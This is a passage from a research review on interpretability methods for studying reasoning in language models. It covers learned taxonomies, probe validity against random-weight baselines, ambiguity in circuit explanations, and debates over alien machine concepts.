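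The names also depend on the wording of the labelling prompt, which told o4-mini to give the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences in each group. When a person named 15 of the categories without seeing o4-mini's titles, eight names matched, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to name the subject matter, writing "Calculate physical properties" for a group that o4-mini called "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues think o4-mini's titles better capture the reasoning, but sentences that share a function may also share a topic, and o4-mini will name functions if it is told to.

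The prompt also had an optional slot for five example categories. Most of the resulting descriptions state what a category excludes, and the same exclusions recur: planning, uncertainty, assumptions, hypotheses and recalled definitions. This repetition suggests that the examples shaped the descriptions.

Scoring also biases the method toward categories that people already understand. A taxonomy scores well when a language model can sort sentences using its descriptions, so a division that matters inside the model being studied but has no simple description in English would score badly. The method does remove one important assumption, though, because nobody trained the autoencoder to separate calculation from recall.

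### Recall, content and abstraction

Each of Venhoff and colleagues' nine taxonomies has at least one category for recalling knowledge and at least one for calculating. Recalling something and working it out can both occur within any of the four kinds of reasoning. For example, a deduction can start from a rule in the prompt or from one the model remembers, and the analogy from Jane Austen to George Orwell depends on knowing who wrote *1984*.

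Evidence from interventions is limited. Ma and colleagues' suppression test compared two ways of getting information, recall and retrieval from the prompt, so it doesn't show that recall and reasoning use different heads.

Another division is between processing that depends on what a problem is about and processing that depends only on its structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, studied this division by giving short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, a city or a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The city or painting is still north of Ali, but people were right only 64 per cent of the time about distant places and 58 per cent about nearby objects. Gemma-4-12b, the model that best matched people's answers, tended to do worse on the same categories of problem as people did (r = 0.89). It scored 61 per cent overall,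 compared with 71 per cent for people.

Each scenario had two versions. One gave an action and asked for the outcome, which is roughly deduction in Peirce's scheme. The other gave the outcome and asked for a missing part of the situation, which is roughly abduction. People did well when they were told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, and were asked where the soup was. They often failed when they were told that the soup was on the table and were asked whether it would get warmer or colder.

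Studdiford and Lupyan then made small changes to the prompts and found that some neurons in the models were more sensitive to specific content and others to structure. When they disturbed each group, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were disproportionately responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's.

This identifies the neurons that make a model answer like a person, which is different from answering correctly. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above the human average, but resembled people less. Structure-sensitive neurons could matter more for those models' correct answers. The division also fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which a task's material predicted which heads were important better than whether the task was induction or analogy.

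### Categories for written reasoning

Researchers can also look for categories in the text a model writes, without recording its internal vectors. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare two models' solutions to the same question and list the features that distinguished them. The language model then marked these features in other solutions, and a simple classifier used them to guess which model had written each one. Whenever the classifier was wrong, the language model proposed more features.

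The resulting categories were 11.7 per cent more accurate than a fixed list of human-defined behaviours at separating Qwen3-32B from its smaller versions. They included circular reasoning and an odd habit of "visualising" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. This is a rare direct comparison of an open taxonomy with a human one, but the goal was to identify which model wrote a text. A habit of phrasing could be very useful for that without being evidence of how either model reasons. The open taxonomy also had an advantage, because the method kept adding features until they helped tell the models apart.

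Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, took the opposite approach, drawing 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. The elements cover properties of valid reasoning (such as logical coherence), control of one's own thinking, ways of organising knowledge, and operations such as verification. They do not include the four traditional kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. The closest elements are forward chaining, which reasons from known facts towards a goal, and abstraction, which generalises from specific cases. So even a taxonomy built from research on people need not use the traditional kinds. This one also has no element for recall or calculation, which are prominent in the taxonomies built from internal vectors.

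GPT-4.1 scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (present) in about 192,000 solutions from 18 sources. To compare models with people, the researchers also recorded people thinking aloud on 30 problems (1,346 transcripts) and collected 450 solutions to the same problems from 15 models. The table shows average scores, adjusted for length.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
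|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Abstraction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Forward chaining and verification were more common in correct solutions, while abstraction made little difference. Together, the elements predicted correctness better for people than for models, whose wrong solutions were often coherent.

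Li and colleagues also used the taxonomy to make a testable prediction. If the order of the elements matters, telling a model to follow the order found in successful solutions should help. For the strongest models, these instructions raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models got worse. The taxonomy is therefore useful for predicting and improving some models' behaviour. However, the experiment did not look at mechanisms, and detailed instructions based on a different taxonomy might also have helped the strongest models.

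### Whether any rival does better

The small operations in *AlgoTrace* have better support on selectivity and double dissociation than any of the four kinds. Lippl and colleagues measured how each vector affected several behaviours, whereas Wang and Lei did not report whether their deduction vector also affected induction. The support is better partly because the operations are smaller. Naming the last node is a single action, so it is easier to isolate than deduction, which can involve reading rules, choosing one and applying it many times.

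Some of the rival categories also work on more than one task. Vectors from competition mathematics made Phi-4 produce more routes, and more nearest-city routes, in the travelling salesperson problem, and Zhang and colleagues used the same features on several sets of problems. None of these studies compared the circuits for different tasks within a category. They also didn't test their categories against the four kinds on the same problems, which would be necessary to show that one partition is better.

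Such a test would have to account for the number of categories. Fifty clusters will almost always fit a set of internal vectors more closely than four, even if many of the boundaries are arbitrary. Researchers could compare partitions with the same number of categories, or judge each partition by how well it predicts results on problems that weren't used to create it.

The two approaches lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers find attention heads that apply a rule to a case, and ablate them while a model writes out solutions to deduction and abduction problems with the same premises. If deduction has its own mechanism and these heads belong to it, the ablation should impair only the deductions. If applying a rule is a small operation that both kinds of reasoning share, the damage should depend on how often each solution uses it, so an abduction that checks three hypotheses by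 working out their consequences should be impaired more than a one-step deduction.

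## Whether borrowed categories mislead interpretability

Even an experiment that tests deduction against smaller operations depends on human descriptions. Peirce described deduction as applying a rule to a case, and researchers would use that description to decide which attention heads to ablate. Critics raise three objections to borrowing human categories: researchers tend to find the categories they look for, models may rely on distinctions people lack, and current methods can support almost any explanation.

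### Finding what the labels describe

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts in networks. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but what it responds to may be systematically different, and a familiar name gives researchers little reason to check.

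*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes and steering vectors give a biased picture of what models contain because they start from labels or contrasts that people chose. Researchers who use them therefore mostly find concepts they could already name. The same bias arises when researchers judge unlabelled groups by how easy they are to describe.

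Hewitt and colleagues propose neologisms, new words for concepts that people and models do not yet share. To demonstrate, they learn a vector for each new word and leave the model's weights unchanged, so users can put the word into ordinary prompts. Two of the words teach the model human concepts, one about answer length and the other about variety among answers. A third stands for the model's own concept of a good response, and people can use the word to learn what that concept is.

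A researcher could write "deduction-M" (M for machine) for whatever a deduction probe detects. The name would usefully remind readers that nobody has yet shown that this matches human deduction, but it would not improve the experiment. If every deductive problem came from one benchmark, the probe might just be detecting features of that benchmark.

### How a label can fail

Researchers who start with a human label can still discover that it is wrong, if the experiment allows for that result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes made many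 errors. When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, linear probes were almost perfect.

Both sets of labels describe the same board, but "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. A direction for "mine" corresponds to different colours at different times, and a linear probe can't correct for this because it only adds up weighted numbers. A non-linear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is, which would explain why Li's team got the error rate as low as 1.7 per cent with the original labels after switching from linear probes. Both teams also found that when they edited the model's representation of the board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board.

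*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a more complete failure, which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in probes for telling true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do this, because it would classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same way. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples.

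A label that has to meet several conditions is more likely to fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and copying the pattern into another input can make the model mistake that input for one with the property.

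The condition about copying suggests a demanding test for deduction. In Abe and colleagues' problem about white balls, for example, the right answer for deduction is "neither", while the right answer for abduction is that the balls were in the bag. If a pattern represents deduction, copying it from other deductive problems into the abduction version should push the model towards "neither". Researchers would also need to test the problems where the answers are reversed, because otherwise a pattern that simply favoured "neither" would pass.

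But the Othello result only partly answers the critics. "Mine" and "yours" are human words too, so the researchers replaced one human label with a better one. If the model had used a distinction that people have no words for, they might never have noticed it.

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model relies on it and people are fundamentally unable to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues describe how researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Those concepts were new to people but not alien in this sense, because the grandmasters could learn them.

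Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They develop this into a principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, and in its weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguments for the principle to future work, but think mechanistic interpretability will fail if even the weak version is false.

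Pierucci and colleagues explore the opposite possibility. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of their case is a mathematical argument about cardinality, the size of infinite sets:

1. At any point in its computation, a model is in one of many possible internal states. Every way of dividing those states into two groups defines a property.
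2. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, in words, mathematics or computer code. All the possible strings would fit on one endless numbered list.
3. If the numbers inside the model had unlimited precision, there would be infinitely many states. By Cantor's theorem, there would then be more properties than any numbered list can hold.
4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

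The existence of properties that have no finite description doesn't imply that a system uses any of them. There are infinitely many possible temperatures, for example, so some sets of temperatures have no finite description. But a thermostat uses only one very simple set, such as all temperatures below 20 degrees.

A real network can't compute an indescribable property, because its code and weights are a finite description of whatever it computes. That description might involve billions of numbers, and people might be unable to make sense of it. Whether they can depends on its complexity and on human understanding, not on the sizes of infinite sets.

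Pierucci and colleagues also consider networks with limited precision. A network with *N* possible states has 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it. Ten units that are either on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Most of these properties would have no short description, but most are also arbitrary groupings of states that training gives the network no reason to use. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions beyond human concepts.

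One proposal is to look for structures that recur reliably across contexts, have repeatable effects when changed, and can be described in human terms only weakly or inconsistently. In one hypothetical example, researchers gradually steer a model from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A halfway point always exists mathematically, but it would matter only if it played a stable part in the model's computation.

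The condition about failed descriptions is the hardest to interpret, because descriptions could be inconsistent either because the structure mixes several ordinary features or because nobody has found the right words yet. For example, the Othello model's representation of the board seemed complicated until researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours".

### Human text and convergence between models

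Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and further training favours answers that people prefer. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts. Such training is weaker evidence that models reason with the same mechanisms as people. The text contains many deductions and analogies, so a model that predicts it well has to handle both. But the text mostly records people's conclusions and stated reasons. The brain studies also suggest that human reasoning may not divide neatly into the four kinds.

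Evidence that separate models converge could also count against the idea that their concepts are alien to humans. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models represent reality in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they learn from different tasks and kinds of data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If the structure of the world causes this convergence, models might also arrive at concepts that people have formed.

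Researchers dispute how far the convergence goes. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić found substantially weaker evidence of overall convergence after adjusting the usual similarity measures for model size. The same items were still close neighbours in different models, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might both place "horse" near "donkey" and "wolf" near "fox", but differ in how far they place "horse" from "wolf".

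The four kinds of reasoning would be a large-scale division. Two models could both represent two syllogisms as similar without both separating deductions from analogies. Finding the same close neighbours in both models is therefore weak evidence that they share the four categories.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that models could also converge on a distinction that people lack. They mention a further hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses.

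Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. They cite move 37 of the second game of Go that the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues think the general concept behind it is still unknown. Superhuman performance doesn't always require new concepts, though, because a program could also win by applying familiar ones to many more positions than a person can consider.

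### Probes that work on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots passed the test by chance.

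*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in language models. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the internal vectors of BERT, an early language model. They repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

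A network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different vectors, and a probe can learn which words go with which label. Comparing the trained model with copies that have random weights shows how much training added to the information already in the words.

The trained model sometimes does better than its random copies. Probes predicted parts of speech significantly better from the middle layers of trained BERT than from the random copies. The researchers also predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160M's vectors for their names. The vectors entering the first layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the model.

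### Many circuits for one small network

Intervening on a network does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for readings in which every unit performed a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activity. The circuits had 535.8 such readings each on average, or about 45,500 in total, and most were incompatible with each other.

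They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that might run each one. They tested each possible match by changing internal values and checking that the network and the algorithm responded the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

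*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the cause with a simpler example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units called A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing A makes no difference as long as B remains, and vice versa, so a circuit that contains only A, only B or both reproduces the network's answers perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

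An incomplete circuit search could undermine a comparison between kinds of reasoning. Suppose a model uses two units, A and B, in the same way for deduction and analogy, but the search happens to return only A for deduction and only B for analogy. The two circuits would not overlap, even though the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

### Remedies for ambiguous explanations

More interventions would identify the right explanation in this example. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the one that includes both units. In a large model, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

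*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with a suitable random or altered network, and reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. The comparison may need only 20 random networks. If none of them matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify what they leave out of a circuit and to validate explanations by several criteria.

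Their evidence comes mostly from toy networks, and they acknowledge that language models may be different. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. In the toy networks, learning several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so it is hard to predict how ambiguous their circuits are.

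Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is a single ideal explanation of how a model works on a given set of inputs. A faithful explanation has to match the model's activity at every layer as well as its final answers. This is a good standard, but more than one explanation may meet it. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of readings that were all consistent with the activity of the units in their circuits.

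The problem also affects categories that humans didn't devise. If a method can support almost any explanation, it can support one based on automatically generated clusters as easily as one based on deduction and analogy. The objection is a reason to test all categories more strictly, but not to prefer new ones.

### Categories as provisional tools

Researchers can't avoid bringing assumptions to a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is built on the assumptions that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction. They also think the best explanation depends on what it is for, since people who only want to steer a model can accept a rougher one than people who have to guarantee its safety.

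Williams and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing models with living things. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of a brain circuit, but it can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level of explanation is the only correct one. Researchers might likewise divide a language model in one way to control its answers and in another to understand how it generalises, and "deduction" could be a useful category for some purposes but not others.

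Some explanations are still better than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers can choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, how well an explanation performs is a matter of fact.

A provisional category also needs a definition, and philosophers disagree about what counts as reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe several accounts. Paul Boghossian holds that people reason only if they take their premises to justify the conclusion. Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on particular content from those that work the same way whatever the content. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a stricter kind of inference, which also requires sentence-like representations and a logical rule geared towards preserving truth. An induction head works on almost any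 words, so it could count as independent of content, but it copies whatever came next last time, which does not preserve truth. Researchers who agree about what a circuit does could therefore still disagree about whether it reasons.

### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 and, more precisely, in 95. Together they produce the right answer. The mix includes mechanisms that amount to general procedures and others that rely on memorised text or superficial patterns.

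Jack Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model's weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt. This supports a division between memorised material and more general procedures, which doesn't follow the boundaries between the four kinds of reasoning.

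A model could use several mechanisms to answer one deductive question in a single forward pass. "Deduction" might then accurately name one of these mechanisms without describing how the model reached its answer. Beckmann and Queloz note that a circuit for syllogisms can process logical form correctly and still be outweighed by mechanisms that respond to content.

To find out which mechanism determines a model's answer, researchers need problems on which the mechanisms produce different answers, such as valid arguments with implausible conclusions. They could ablate each mechanism in turn and measure how the answers change. Researchers can't identify the mechanism from correct answers alone, which is why Beckmann and Queloz think that even a model with genuine understanding deserves less trust than a person who relies on a few general principles. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and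 Queloz argue that people can override theirs.

### What would change each side's mind

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, so a single experiment is unlikely to refute their position. It would be much weaker if human labels, fixed in advance, kept predicting how models respond to new formats, topics and interventions. Someone who thinks deduction is a mechanism should give up the claim if the label fails such tests, or if a rival grouping with the same number of categories predicts the results better.

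Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if the weak version of explanatory optimism were refuted, researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider changing their focus. One important alien concept would refute the strong version, but refuting the weak version would require such concepts to account for much of a model's important behaviour. It would also be hard to prove that a concept is alien, since somebody might find a way to explain it later.

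People who expect to find xeno-representations can always blame a failed search on the methods. Natural language autoencoders could provide a better test. They translate a model's internal vectors into text and then try to rebuild the vectors from the text alone. If the model worked just as well with the rebuilt vectors, it would be unlikely to rely on many distinctions that language can't express. But the text could still be a code that only the autoencoder can decode, so people would also have to show that they can predict the model's behaviour from the descriptions.

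Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks their problem disappears in large models must show why. Independent teams could do this by searching the same model with different methods, reaching the same explanation, and finding interventions that rule out its rivals. A researcher who reports a deduction circuit should stop calling it the mechanism for deduction if an incompatible circuit passes all the same tests. If the same method finds an equally good "deduction circuit" in a network with random weights, its result in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned to deduce.
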